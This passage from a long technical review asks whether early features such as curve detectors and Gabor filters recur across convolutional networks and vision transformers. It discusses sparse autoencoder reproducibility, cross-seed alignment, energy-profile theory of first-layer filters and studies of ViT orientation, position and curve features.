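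The ten well-studied curve detectors in InceptionV1 leave gaps between their preferred orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers and tested the resulting features on synthetic curves. Some closely matched the known units, and others filled several of the gaps. Counting only units would therefore miss some of InceptionV1's curve detectors. In a comparison of two networks, the same mistake would make a shared family of features look incomplete in one of them.

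Gorton also examined a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three features: two ordinary curve detectors and a leftover detector for both curves. With a stronger penalty on activity, the leftover feature shrank and the other two grew. The leftover feature was probably an artefact, but the result also means the list of features depends on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton describes the work as a very early report of examples, without a systematic count.

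SAEs can also make identical networks look different. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same layer of the same language model, with the same data in the same order. Only the SAEs' random starting weights differed. They counted a feature as shared if its input weights and its output weights both best matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. Just 42% of 32,768 features were shared for the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B.

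Each comparison used only one model, so differences between models can't explain the disagreement. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a single SAE had probably missed real structure. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

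It is unclear how much of this applies to early vision. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, smaller dictionaries agreed better, as did SAEs that penalise total activity instead of fixing the number of active features. Gorton's SAEs have both properties. But curve detectors may still be hard to match because orientation is continuous. An SAE has to represent the full circle of orientations with a limited number of directions, and two SAEs could divide the circle in different places. Goodfire, an interpretability company, distinguishes three ways in which SAE directions can represent the same curved shape. It has also developed block-sparse featurizers, which look for groups of directions instead of single directions, and has applied them to vision models. Comparing whole groups might avoid some false disagreements caused by where each SAE divides the circle.

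### Agreement from early layers to late ones

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, ran several of these comparisons on the same networks. They trained pairs of ResNet18s, ResNet50s, VGG16s and VGG19s on ImageNet from different seeds. For each layer they found the best one-to-one pairing, the best rotation or reflection (the Procrustes method), and the best linear map, then correlated the aligned responses. Agreement was highest in the earliest layers by all three methods and declined with depth. Linear maps did only slightly better than rotations, so most of the difference between seeds amounts to a rotation.

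They also applied a random rotation to one network and looked for the best one-to-one pairing again. Their scores range widely between layers, with minimums of 0.20 to 0.29 before rotation. The maximums presumably come from early layers, though the two in each row may come from different ones:

| Network | Highest one-to-one score | Highest after random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.721 | 0.581 |
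| ResNet50 | 0.791 | 0.739 |
| VGG16 | 0.746 | 0.599 |
| VGG19 | 0.799 | 0.562 |

The scores after rotation are surprisingly high. A random mixture of edge and colour detectors is not a recognisable feature, yet it can correlate at 0.6 or 0.7 with a unit in another network, probably because a few strong signals, such as overall contrast, affect most early units at once. A correlation of 0.7 by itself is therefore poor evidence of a shared feature. The drop after rotation is better evidence, and it occurred in almost every layer.

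Training increased the average Procrustes score over that of untrained networks by 145% in the first half of the networks and by 494% in the second half. Scores are highest in the very first convolutional layers, but they are least informative about learning there, because training barely changed them and sometimes lowered them. Kapoor and colleagues explain that these layers are close to linear maps of the image even before training, so a rotation can align them well.

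Most of the agreement appeared within the first epoch (one pass through the training images), long before accuracy peaked. Kapoor and colleagues take this as evidence against the few-solutions view and for shared images and architecture as the explanation. This is a fair challenge, but one pass through ImageNet covers more than a million labelled photographs, and the networks had already learned much of the task by then. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know when in the first epoch the agreement arises, and that their measures may miss later changes.

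Kapoor and colleagues repeated the study with ResNet50s trained by a self-supervised method called MoCo. Agreement again declined with depth, and rotation lowered the average one-to-one score by about 15%. For ViTs, rotation made no detectable difference, which suggests that two ViTs do not share axes at all. ViTs use a smoother function instead of zeroing negative sums, and Kapoor and colleagues suspect that this leaves the axes freer to rotate. But they measured only the class token, an extra slot that gathers information from the patches. It contains no information about the image until attention supplies it, so the result is weak evidence of how a ViT's first layer responds to edges.

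### What a fair test holds fixed

Researchers should compare two networks on the same images and, unless they are testing the effect of the training photographs, use networks trained on the same ones. The number of images also matters. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that most versions of CKA stabilize at about ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The choice of images seems to matter less for early layers than for late ones. When Kapoor and colleagues tried 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs, early layers agreed about as well as before, but later layers diverged.

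A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect its response, and its size may differ greatly between layers with the same number in different networks. In the first layer it is 11 pixels across in AlexNet and 3 in VGG16, while a ViT's patches are commonly 16 pixels across. A filter 3 pixels wide is too small to hold a grating with several broad stripes, so VGG16 could still learn such a filter in a later layer even though its first layer has none. It is fairer to compare units with receptive fields of similar size, whichever layers they are in.

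Each type of network also needs at least two seeds, because agreement between seeds sets a realistic ceiling. Yamins and Nayebi describe a similar standard for models of the brain, which should match a brain as closely as individual brains match one another. If A′ and B′ are second copies of A and B with new seeds, one reasonable correction is

adjusted score = s(A, B) / √( s(A, A′) · s(B, B′) )

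Suppose two CNNs agree at 0.75, two ViTs at 0.60, and a CNN and a ViT at 0.50. Adjusted for the agreement within each architecture, the CNN-ViT score is about 0.75, so the raw score considerably understates their similarity. Any SAEs used in the comparison also need repeat runs, so that variation between runs can be accounted for. A floor for the score is just as useful, and untrained or randomly rotated networks can provide one.

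Sometimes the ceiling is barely above the floor. If two ViTs really share no axes, failing to match a ViT's units to a CNN's doesn't show whether their features differ. Comparing tuning curves or directions in the layer would be a better test.

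## Why first-layer filters recur in convolutional networks

Almost every CNN trained on photographs learns Gabor filters in its first layer, but that does not mean recognising objects requires them. Edge filters also form in systems that have no task, and a CNN's first layer learns to respond to much the same features when its training labels are meaningless.

### Edge filters without a task

Two studies from 1996 derived edge filters from photographs alone, in order to explain why many cells in the visual cortex respond to edges of one orientation. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, supposed that an efficient system describes each image with a few active elements out of many. They approximated a patch of an image as a weighted sum of patterns,

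I(x, y) ≈ Σ a_i · φ_i(x, y)

and adjusted the patterns φ to minimise

cost = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ a_i · φ_i(x, y)]² + β · Σ S(a_i)

The squared term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The term with weight β penalises codes that spread activity over many patterns. Several choices of the function S, including the absolute value, gave similar results. Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on patches 16 pixels wide from ten photographs of the American northwest. Nearly all the patterns became localised, oriented and selective for one spatial scale, like Gabor filters. Researchers call this method sparse coding, and sparse autoencoders apply the same idea to a network's internal activity.

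In *Edges are the 'Independent Components' of Natural Scenes*, Bell and Sejnowski (1996) applied independent component analysis (ICA) to 17,595 patches from four pictures of trees and leaves. ICA is a method for finding filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. Of the 144 resulting filters, 106 were oriented, 37 were small checkerboards and one responded to overall brightness.

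Photographs contain enough structure to produce Gabor-like filters when the training objective rewards sparse or independent outputs. But an image classifier is trained only to reduce classification errors, and it is not obvious why that should lead to similar filters.

### The energy profile

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, answer part of this question. Their measure starts from the principal components of image patches, which are the directions along which the patches vary most. In photographs, the leading components are smooth changes across the patch, and later ones are finer and finer stripes. A colour patch three pixels wide has 27 numbers and therefore 27 components. The energy of K filters at component u_i is

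e_i² = (1/K) · Σ (w_k · u_i)²

where w_k is the k-th filter and the sum runs over all K filters. The energy profile lists e_i for every component. Random starting filters have a nearly flat profile. Trained ones respond weakly to the coarsest and finest patterns and most strongly to those in between.

Chowers and Weiss correlated the profiles of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on CelebA, which contains photographs of faces.

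| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, different seeds | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG11, different first-layer widths | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| VGG11, true and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| VGG11, trained and untrained | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

Comparing networks trained on true and random labels isolates the effect of the task. A network trained on random labels can only memorise the arbitrary class assigned to each picture, so no type of filter should be especially useful. Yet its profile was very close to that of a network trained on the true labels. On all three datasets, scrambling the labels changed the profile less than switching from VGG11 to ResNet18 did.

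Chowers and Weiss also froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only the layers above. On CIFAR-10, deep VGG networks reached almost the same training and validation accuracy as they did with a trained first layer, because the later layers learned to compensate. The difference was smaller in deeper networks.

A feature can therefore recur across networks without being necessary for the task, because recurrence only shows what training tends to produce. To find out whether the task requires a feature, researchers have to remove it, as Chowers and Weiss did. Their result is also hard to reconcile with the few-solutions view, unless ordinary CNNs are too far from minimal for the theorems to apply.

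The frozen-layer experiment was a fairly easy test, however. VGG's first layer computes 64 sums from 27 numbers, so even random filters lose little information. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and take in 363 numbers each. Sixty-four random filters of that size would probably discard much more information, and later layers might not be able to compensate.

Filters that a network can do without may still be useful. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a VGG16 on 20,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images and then on 25,000 new ones. It learned the new images faster than a network trained from scratch, even after they rescaled its weights to their original size. When they changed the starting scale of the weights and the number of random classes, the early training slowed later learning instead. They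 traced this to the later layers having become too specialised.

### Where the profile comes from

Maennel and colleagues also proved part of the explanation for networks trained on Gaussian inputs with random labels. Reversing the sign of one principal component in every image does not change the distribution of images. The labels contain no information about that component, and the starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction. Training must therefore be just as likely to produce a given set of weights as the same set with that component reversed. This is possible only if the weights along different components are uncorrelated, so the filters must have the same principal components as the data. The argument holds for any architecture and learning rate, but it does not determine how strong each component will be in the filters.

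The alignment also appeared in experiments with real photographs and real labels. Maennel and colleagues explain that very small patches are nearly independent of the label. A brown patch three pixels wide might come from a dog, a deer or a truck.

Chowers and Weiss worked out the strengths for a much simpler network. It has one layer of filters, averages their outputs over the whole image, never replaces negative sums with zero, and learns by reducing squared error. Let m_i be the strength of component i in the average filter. Apart from constants, each training step changes it to

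m_i(t) = m_i(t − 1) − η · (λ_i² · m_i(t − 1) − b_i)

where η is the step size, λ_i² is the variance of the patches along component i, and b_i measures how that component varies with the labels in the training set. If the strength starts at zero, it approaches b_i / λ_i², and it does so faster when λ_i² is large.

If patches and labels are unrelated, b_i ought to be zero. But any finite training set contains some accidental correlation, and its typical size is proportional to λ_i, because a component that varies more also produces larger accidents. Substituting this into the solution gives

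e_i ∝ |1 − (1 − ηλ_i²)^t| · λ_i / (η² λ_i²)

after t steps, plus a remainder that disappears as the starting weights shrink. The factor η² is the same for every component, so it does not affect the shape of the profile. The labels have dropped out altogether, which is why true and random ones should give the same result.

For example, take η = 0.1 and three components with variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01:

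| Training steps | λ² = 1 | λ² = 0.1 | λ² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41 | 15 | 5 |
| 50 | 99 | 125 | 49 |
| 500 | 100 | 314 | 394 |
| Limit | 100 | 316 | 1,000 |

Early in training, the component with the largest variance dominates. After 50 steps, that component has almost stopped growing, the one with the smallest variance has barely started, and the profile peaks at the middle one. If training continued forever, the profile would become proportional to 1/λ.

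A filter bank with this final profile whitens the images. It amplifies each component in inverse proportion to its strength in the images, which removes the correlation between outputs at different positions. Because neighbouring pixels are alike, this removes a lot of redundancy. Real training stops too early to whiten the finest patterns, which would explain the peak at intermediate ones.

Although the formula was derived from a simple network, it fits ordinary CNNs well. Its correlation with their profiles averaged 0.90 for five ImageNet models, 0.94 for CIFAR-10 and 0.96 for CelebA. Chowers and Weiss chose t to give the best fit, which raises these correlations, but adjusting one parameter cannot make the formula fit every possible profile. Its correlation with randomly initialized filters was only about 0.1.

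They also checked for whitening directly. Pixels ten apart had a correlation above 0.5. Random filters left this correlation almost unchanged, but learned filters reduced it to about 0.2.

### Breaking the recurrence

If the profile is the same for true and random labels because small patches contain almost no information about the class, it should change when patches do contain that information. Chowers and Weiss tested this by giving CIFAR-10 new labels. They chose one principal component, sorted the images by how much energy their patches had along it, and divided them into ten equal classes. With the fifteenth component, the correlation between the profiles for the new labels and random labels fell to about 0. Across the other components they tried, the correlation fell more for those that networks trained on random labels hardly learn.

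A second experiment amplified one component in every patch without changing the labels. The profiles for true and random labels stayed similar, and the formula still described them with the new variance.

The formula probably does not predict the first result. It uses the correlation between the labels and the component's signed value, but the new labels depended on the component's square, so positive and negative values should roughly cancel. The experiment is better evidence for the general idea that labels matter when patches predict them than for this formula.

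Still, the derivation shows that the filters recur only under certain conditions. Naming objects meets those conditions, but other tasks might not. A network that sorts fabrics by weave, or photographs by sharpness, could need a different first layer because the answer is visible in a small patch. The derivation also assumes gradient descent on ordinary images. Adversarial training, for instance, which alters the images, produces smoother filters.

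### Many filters with the same profile

Someone who believes edge detectors are universal for a deeper reason could reply that an energy profile is much coarser than a feature, since very different filters can have identical profiles.

Bell and Sejnowski make the point with whitening itself. A table of filters W whitens patches x whenever

Wᵀ W = (average of x xᵀ)⁻¹

and many tables satisfy this equation. One solution consists of stripes that cover the whole patch. Another consists of tiny spots with an opposite surround, each centred on a different pixel. ICA gives a third, made mostly of oriented edges. All three have exactly the profile 1/λ, but only the ICA filters look like those of a CNN. The random rotation with which Khosla and Williams made AlexNet's edge detectors unrecognisable would also leave its energy profile unchanged.

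Olshausen and Field give another reason to doubt that the formula explains edges at all. They point out that principal components look the same for photographs and for random noise with the same mix of spatial frequencies, even though the noise has no edges. The formula depends on the images only through the variance of each component, so it predicts the same profile for a network trained on noise. Edges, especially curved ones, involve relations among many pixels at once, which correlations between pairs of pixels cannot capture.

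A more basic limitation of the simplified network is that every filter receives the same gradient. Training therefore adds the same pattern to all of them, and can't develop one filter for vertical edges and another for horizontal ones. In a real CNN, negative sums are set to zero and later layers have learned weights, so each filter gets its own gradient. Some difference of this kind must be why the filters spread over many orientations.

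It is well established that a first layer's overall sensitivity to different spatial frequencies can recur without a meaningful task, but there is less evidence that individual Gabor filters can. Maennel and colleagues displayed filters from 70 networks trained on random labels and remarked that the alignment with the data was not obvious from single filters.

### CNNs whose early filters differ

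Many filter banks can whiten an image, so the architecture may influence which one a network learns. Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*. They trained networks to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images, using two convolutional layers to model the retina and the layers after them to model the visual cortex. They varied the number of units in the second layer, which represented the narrow optic nerve.

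When the narrow layer had 32 units, most of its filters were oriented. With four, two or one, the filters became centre-surround, responding to a light spot in a dark surround or the reverse, and oriented filters appeared one layer later. Lindsey and colleagues measured orientation by dividing each filter's response to a bar at its best angle by its response to a bar at right angles to that. In networks with a single unit in the narrow layer, the average ratio was 1.56 in that layer and 3.05 in the next. Random noise patterns had a ratio of 1.97, so the filters in the narrow layer were rounder than expected by chance.

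These networks developed different filters because of how much information the layer could pass on, not because of their images, labels or learning algorithm, which were the same. When Lindsey and colleagues put two narrow layers in a row, both developed centre-surround filters, and oriented ones appeared only where the network widened again. They also found that the narrow layer mainly whitened its input. Both types of network may therefore reduce redundancy, but with different filters.

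This is a mild failure of universality, because oriented filters still formed, though in a different layer. A researcher who compared only second layers would have concluded that half the networks lacked them. The networks were small, and their narrow layers were far narrower than those of ordinary image classifiers.

The depth of the rest of the network matters too. The model retina responded less linearly and separated the classes better when few layers followed it. With many layers above it, it preserved more of the image, and the later layers did the sorting. Slapik (2025), in *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity*, followed this up by training versions of LeNet5, a small CNN from the 1990s, with two to five layers on CIFAR-10, ten of each. First-layer filters in the two-layer networks responded strongly to fewer images and preferred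 one class more strongly than those in the four- and five-layer networks.

This agrees with the frozen-layer experiment, in which random filters made less difference in deeper VGG networks. A shallow network has to start separating classes right away, so its first layer depends more on the task. Slapik's networks had only six filters in the first layer and reached test accuracies of about 55 to 60%, so the effect may be much weaker in the deep networks that most researchers study.

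Two large CNNs can also differ soon after the first layer. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, compared VGG-19 with ResNet-50. For each unit, they generated a set of images that all excited it strongly but differed as much as possible from one another. If a unit is phase-invariant, the set shows the same stripes or texture shifted to different positions. The complex Gabor units of InceptionV1 are partly phase-invariant.

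VGG-19 had many units whose response hardly changed when the texture moved. ResNet-50 had almost none in layers with similarly sized receptive fields, although both networks were trained on ImageNet and were about equally accurate. A VGG-19 with random weights showed much less invariance of any kind, so the trained network's invariance depended on training as well as architecture.

Cadena and colleagues concluded that the two architectures learn quite different early features. That may be too strong, because they examined single units in one network of each type, and ResNet-50 could represent the same textures through combinations of units. But anyone who claims that the same units recur in every CNN would have to explain this result, which comes from two of the most widely used CNNs.

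### Similarity beyond the first layer

Filters in later layers are harder to compare, because their inputs are the outputs of other units and each network arranges those differently. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, handled this by separating each filter's spatial pattern of weights across neighbouring positions from the weights that combine its input channels. A channel is the output of one earlier unit at every position in the image.

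The principal components of the filters' spatial patterns were nearly the same in every layer of a VGG-11 from the second upwards. They were also similar for filters three, five and seven pixels wide, and for networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Training on random labels produced a slightly distorted version of the same components.

To compare the channel weights, Guth and Ménard fixed the spatial patterns, trained only the channel weights, and rotated one network's layers to match the other's. They scored similarity on a scale where 0 is the value expected after a random rotation and 1 is roughly the highest two networks could reach. Networks trained on different datasets, including two non-overlapping sets of 100 ImageNet classes, had similar channel weights through much of their depth, though less so in later layers.

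Here, however, networks trained on true labels had a similarity of only about 0.2 to networks trained on random labels. Two networks trained on different random labels closely resembled each other up to the fifth layer, so they had learned a consistent way of combining channels, but a different one from that produced by object recognition.

Labels may influence later layers more than the first because a later unit covers a larger region of the image, which is often enough to predict the label, while three pixels seldom are. Explanations that leave out the training task therefore work best for the first layer and less well for later layers.

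Work from 2025 extends the finding about spatial patterns to newer CNNs. Depthwise separable networks build the same division into their architecture by filtering each channel separately in one step and mixing the channels in another. *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2025) reports that the spatial filters of these networks remain generic in all layers, and that frozen filters from a network trained on other data work well. In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025), the group reduced thousands of filters to scaled and shifted copies of eight. Networks with those eight frozen exceeded 80% accuracy on ImageNet. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) reports that the patterns resemble Gaussian blobs and their derivatives, which include simple edge filters.

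High accuracy with eight frozen filters does not show that a network needs those particular filters. Guth and Ménard cite a 2022 experiment by Cazenavette and colleagues in which networks with spatial filters frozen at random values performed similarly to networks with learned filters, as long as they could learn to mix the channels. The eight patterns may simply be a common result of training, like the energy profile of a first layer.

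None of this explains why curve detectors recur. A unit detects curves because of which earlier units it combines and where along the arc each of them must respond. The same few spatial patterns could serve a curve detector or a fur detector, depending on the channel weights, and these weights changed the most when Guth and Ménard randomised the labels. A more direct test would be to train CNNs on random labels and use synthetic arcs to look for curve detectors in their early layers. If the detectors still formed, the images and the learning algorithm would be enough to explain them. If they did not, their recurrence in ordinary classifiers would be better evidence that training to recognise objects encourages networks to learn them.

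## Early layers in vision transformers

A CNN's design constrains its early features through overlapping windows, small receptive fields and the same weights at every position. A ViT drops or loosens these constraints, so comparing the two can show which early features depend on them. ViTs still learn to detect colours, lines, textures and curves, but some of their early detectors work only when the pattern fits inside a single patch.

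### Patches without overlap

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the ViT by changing the transformers used for language as little as possible. A typical input image is 224 pixels square. Patches 16 pixels wide divide it into a 14 by 14 grid of 196, each containing 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network multiplies these numbers by a learned table E:

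embedding of patch n = E · x_n

where x_n lists the patch's pixel values. In the Base model the embedding also has 768 numbers, so this step need not lose any information.

A ViT's patch embedding is a convolution with a filter that is 16 pixels wide and moves 16 pixels at a time. Xiao, Singh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* that CNNs more often begin with a stack of filters that are three pixels wide and move two pixels at a time. The ViT lacks the constraint of overlap between filter positions, which matters when the image shifts. If a filter moves s pixels at a time, shifting the image by a multiple of s in both directions moves the outputs without changing their values, except at the borders. Any other shift changes the values. One shift in four is therefore harmless when s = 2, but only one in 256 when s = 16.

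Dosovitskiy and colleagues displayed the main principal components of the filters in the rows of E for ViT-L/32, a Large model with 32-pixel patches, and judged that they could plausibly describe the fine structure within a patch. Like an energy profile, these components show little about whether single filters look like Gabor filters. Single filters may not mean much in a ViT, because nothing sets negative sums to zero at this point, so later layers can easily undo any rotation of the whole set.

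The filters may not need training. Xiao and colleagues cite an experiment in which Chen and colleagues froze E at its random starting weights and found that self-supervised training became more stable. Freezing E probably works for the same reason as freezing the first layer in Chowers and Weiss's VGG networks, since E can have as many outputs as inputs.

### Position and attention

So far the network has no record of where each patch came from. It therefore adds a learned vector p_n for each place in the grid:

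z_n = E · x_n + p_n

The position vectors contain no information about the layout of the image when training starts. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that by the end of training, nearby patches have similar position vectors, and so do patches in the same row or column. Later units receive this position information along with the content, so they don't have to treat every position alike. A unit can learn to respond to a curve only near the top of the image, or to the top of the image regardless of what it shows.

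Attention then lets the patches exchange information. The network multiplies each z_n by three more learned tables to get a query q_n, a key k_n and a value v_n. The output for patch i is

o_i = Σ_j A_ij · v_j, with A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where d is the length of the queries and keys. The weights A_ij for each patch i add up to one. A convolution has a similar form,

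o_i = Σ_j W_(j−i) · z_j

but its weights W depend only on the offset from i to j, and they are zero outside a small window. Attention weights depend on what the patches contain and where they are, and a patch on the far side of the image can have the largest one. The missing constraint is locality.

A ViT can still learn to act locally. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own weights. A head whose queries and keys depend mostly on the position vectors could, for example, always attend to the patch on the left. Xiao and colleagues note that multi-head attention is strictly more general than convolution. After attention, a feed-forward layer processes each patch separately, using the same weights for every patch. Both steps add their results to the residual stream.

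### Which layers resemble a ResNet's

In the best-known comparison of the two architectures, *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) studied four ViTs and two ResNets. They trained most of their models on JFT-300M, Google's in-house collection of about 300 million labelled images. For every pair of layers, they calculated CKA on 10,240 images using a version that corrects for small samples, repeated this 20 times and took the average.

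Early and late layers were fairly similar within a ViT, while the layers of a ResNet fell into distinct stages. The lower half of the ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The last third of the ViT was less similar to all parts of the ResNet.

| Networks compared | Lowest ResNet layers | Most similar ViT layers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 and ViT-B/32 | 60 | About the lowest 25 |
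| ResNet152 and ViT-H/14 | 100 | The lowest 30 |

These counts treat normalisation steps and the activity inside blocks as layers, so they are much higher than the number of transformer blocks, which is 12 in ViT-B/32. Still, a ViT evidently needs fewer steps than a ResNet to reach a similar arrangement of images. One likely reason is that a ResNet's receptive fields grow gradually, while a ViT can combine distant regions immediately.

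Lu and colleagues summarise this comparison one way, and Yamins and Nayebi summarise it the opposite way. The heatmaps support Yamins and Nayebi, because early layers in one model correspond to early layers in the other, though at different depths. They are also hard to reconcile with the strong form of the view that low-level features depend on the model. But CKA scores can't show that a ViT has curve detectors, and some of the similarity would probably appear in untrained networks too.

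Raghu and colleagues did find a difference within the first block. For each attention head, they measured the average distance in pixels between a patch and the places it attended to, weighted by attention, over 5,000 images. The lowest layers contained both local heads and heads that attended across most of the image, while every head in the highest layers was global. They then grouped the first block's heads by attention distance and compared each group's output with the ResNet's lower layers. CKA fell steadily as attention distance grew. The local heads therefore compute features closer to a CNN's, and the global heads add features that an early CNN layer could not have.

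The gradient results were similar. Receptive fields in the lower layers were larger in ViTs than in ResNets, yet each position still depended strongly on its own patch, largely because skip connections copy a patch's information forward past the attention step. In the first half of the ViT, skip connections also copied the class token forward largely unchanged. This is another reason to give little weight to Kapoor and colleagues' result for ViTs, which concerned only this token.

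Attention is probably not essential for the overall pattern. MLP-Mixer, like a ViT, cuts the image into patches and mixes information between all of them, but it does not use attention. In a preliminary comparison, Raghu and colleagues found that its layers behaved more like a ViT's than a ResNet's.

*Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) correlated the layers of vision transformers and CNNs with EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp. The first transformer blocks matched the recordings less well than the first CNN layers did. Overall, however, the two architectures were about equally aligned with the brain's earliest visual response, so the features that matter for that response may sit at different depths in each architecture.

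### Local attention and the size of the training set

Whether a ViT learns to attend locally depends on how much training data it has. ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 did not develop local attention heads in their lowest layers when trained only on ImageNet (1.3 million images), and they were much less accurate than the same models trained on JFT-300M. Raghu and colleagues conclude that using local information early, as CNNs do by design, is probably important for good performance.

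ViT-B/32 is an exception because it learned local attention even when trained on ImageNet alone, and pretraining on JFT-300M hardly improved its accuracy. So the number of images needed for local attention to appear depends on the model, and larger models seem to need more. Local attention and accuracy went together in both cases, but neither necessarily causes the other, as both might result from having enough data for the model's size.

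Apart from their local heads, early layers seem to need less training data than later ones. When Raghu and colleagues trained ViTs on just 3% of JFT-300M, the lower layers were very similar to those of a model trained on the full dataset, but the higher layers were less so, especially in the larger model. This does not contradict the absence of local heads in models trained only on ImageNet, because 3% of JFT-300M is still about nine million images, several times as many as ImageNet contains.

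Early features in a large ViT become local only with enough training data, whereas those in a CNN are local whatever the training set. This weakens the universality claim. Someone who surveyed only well-trained models would find local processing almost everywhere and could miss its dependence on data.

### Oriented features without convolution

*IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of ViT directly for orientation selectivity, with striped gratings in 36 orientations, four phases and five spatial frequencies. It then trained SAEs on each model's responses to photographs and measured how strongly each feature preferred one orientation. In most models, the early and middle layers had the most orientation-selective features. Tuning widths were mostly 15 to 40 degrees, as in the primary visual cortex. The training objective affected how deep into the network the selectivity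 lasted.

A ViT evidently doesn't need convolutions to develop oriented features. In OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a large model trained on captioned images, the early-to-middle layers had more orientation-selective units than those of an untrained copy. The shallowest layers reached their final state first.

Transformers can also learn edge features without training on photographs. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) describes transformers trained on simulated retinal waves, the patches of spontaneous activity that sweep across the retina before birth. Untrained transformers had no oriented edge representations in any layer. After training, the early layers had robust edge representations, which became more structured with more waves. Scrambled waves had no such effect. These results fit the view that common structure in the input explains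 much of the recurrence of early features, since retinal waves show no objects. They also extend that view, because the structure need not come from the outside world.

Mohan and colleagues' test reveals little about position because they averaged each feature's response over all patches and combined the four phases before calculating its tuning. A feature that responded to vertical edges in only a quarter of the grid could therefore look just as selective as one that responded everywhere. The gratings may also have been coarse. Mohan and colleagues give the highest frequency as 0.75 · P / 2 cycles per image, where P is the patch width. For 16-pixel patches, that is six cycles across the image, or one every 37 pixels, more than two patch widths.

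### Reading 6,600 features

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examines individual features in three models: a ViT trained with ImageNet labels, CLIP (which learns to match images with captions) and DINOv2 (which learns without labels). The researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream at each layer and annotated 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total.

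The researchers first checked that the SAE features were worth annotating. Raters judged 640 examples per layer, a mix of SAE features and single units, without knowing which were which. Both the researchers and 16 non-experts found the SAE features easier to interpret than the single units at every layer. Features in the early and late layers were clearer than those in the middle layers, which included concepts such as the gap between two objects.

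Early features look meaningless when displayed in the usual way, as the whole images that activate them most, because many respond to only a few patches, sometimes just one. When the researchers instead displayed the patches that activated each feature most, they could see that early features mostly detected colours, lines and other simple patterns. Features for object parts and whole objects became more common in later layers. The trend was similar in all three models.

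This is good evidence for the weakest version of the universality claim, that the same kinds of feature appear in different networks. But people defined the categories, and "line" covers any straight or curved structure within a patch, so two features with the same label could be quite different. The SAEs kept a fixed number of features active, and Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs of this type learned less consistent features across seeds. Retraining the SAEs with different seeds would show which of the 6,600 features are stable.

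Some early features respond to the place rather than the picture. To find them, the researchers calculated

I = (1/T) · Σ_n [ f_n · log(f_n / f) + (1 − f_n) · log((1 − f_n) / (1 − f)) ]

where T is the number of patches, f_n is how often the feature is active at patch n, and f is how often it is active overall. A feature that is equally common everywhere scores zero, and they counted anything above 0.05 as a position detector. In the early layers, these features tended to mark particular rows, columns or patches. In deeper layers they were more diffuse. Together they covered the whole grid.

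The cutoff favours features that detect whole rows or columns over those that detect single patches. With 196 patches and natural logarithms, a feature that always fired along one row and nowhere else would score 0.26, but a perfect detector for one patch would score only 0.03. The study may therefore have undercounted the most precise position detectors, although the researchers report that other reasonable thresholds gave similar results.

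The early layers of ViTs contain position detectors, a family of features that the 2020 universality claim did not include. Researchers had already found these detectors in language models, which, like ViTs, add position information to their inputs. In this respect, a ViT's first layers resemble a language model more than they resemble InceptionV1.

### Curve detectors and the test for them

The second layer of the supervised ViT has curve detectors. Their radial tuning curves, measured as Cammarata and colleagues had done for InceptionV1, show that each detector prefers a particular angle and that together they cover the full circle. This appears to support the stronger universality claim, that complete families of features recur.

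The test was lenient, however. The researchers made synthetic images with a curve inside each patch, varying its angle and curvature. For each image they took the feature's highest response at any patch. Then, for each angle, they took the highest response across all the images with that angle. This leaves at least three ways for a poor detector to pass:

- It could respond at only one of the 196 places in the grid.
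- It could respond to only one curvature.
- It could fail whenever a curve crosses from one patch into the next, because the test had no such curves.

The last gap is the most serious. An arc ten pixels wide and ten pixels high fits inside a 16-pixel patch at 7 × 7 = 49 of the 256 possible offsets, or 19%. A feature that didn't respond to arcs split across patches would miss the other 81% and still have a perfect tuning curve. For an arc 14 pixels across, it would miss 96%. Longer curves, such as the rim of a plate, usually don't fit inside a patch.

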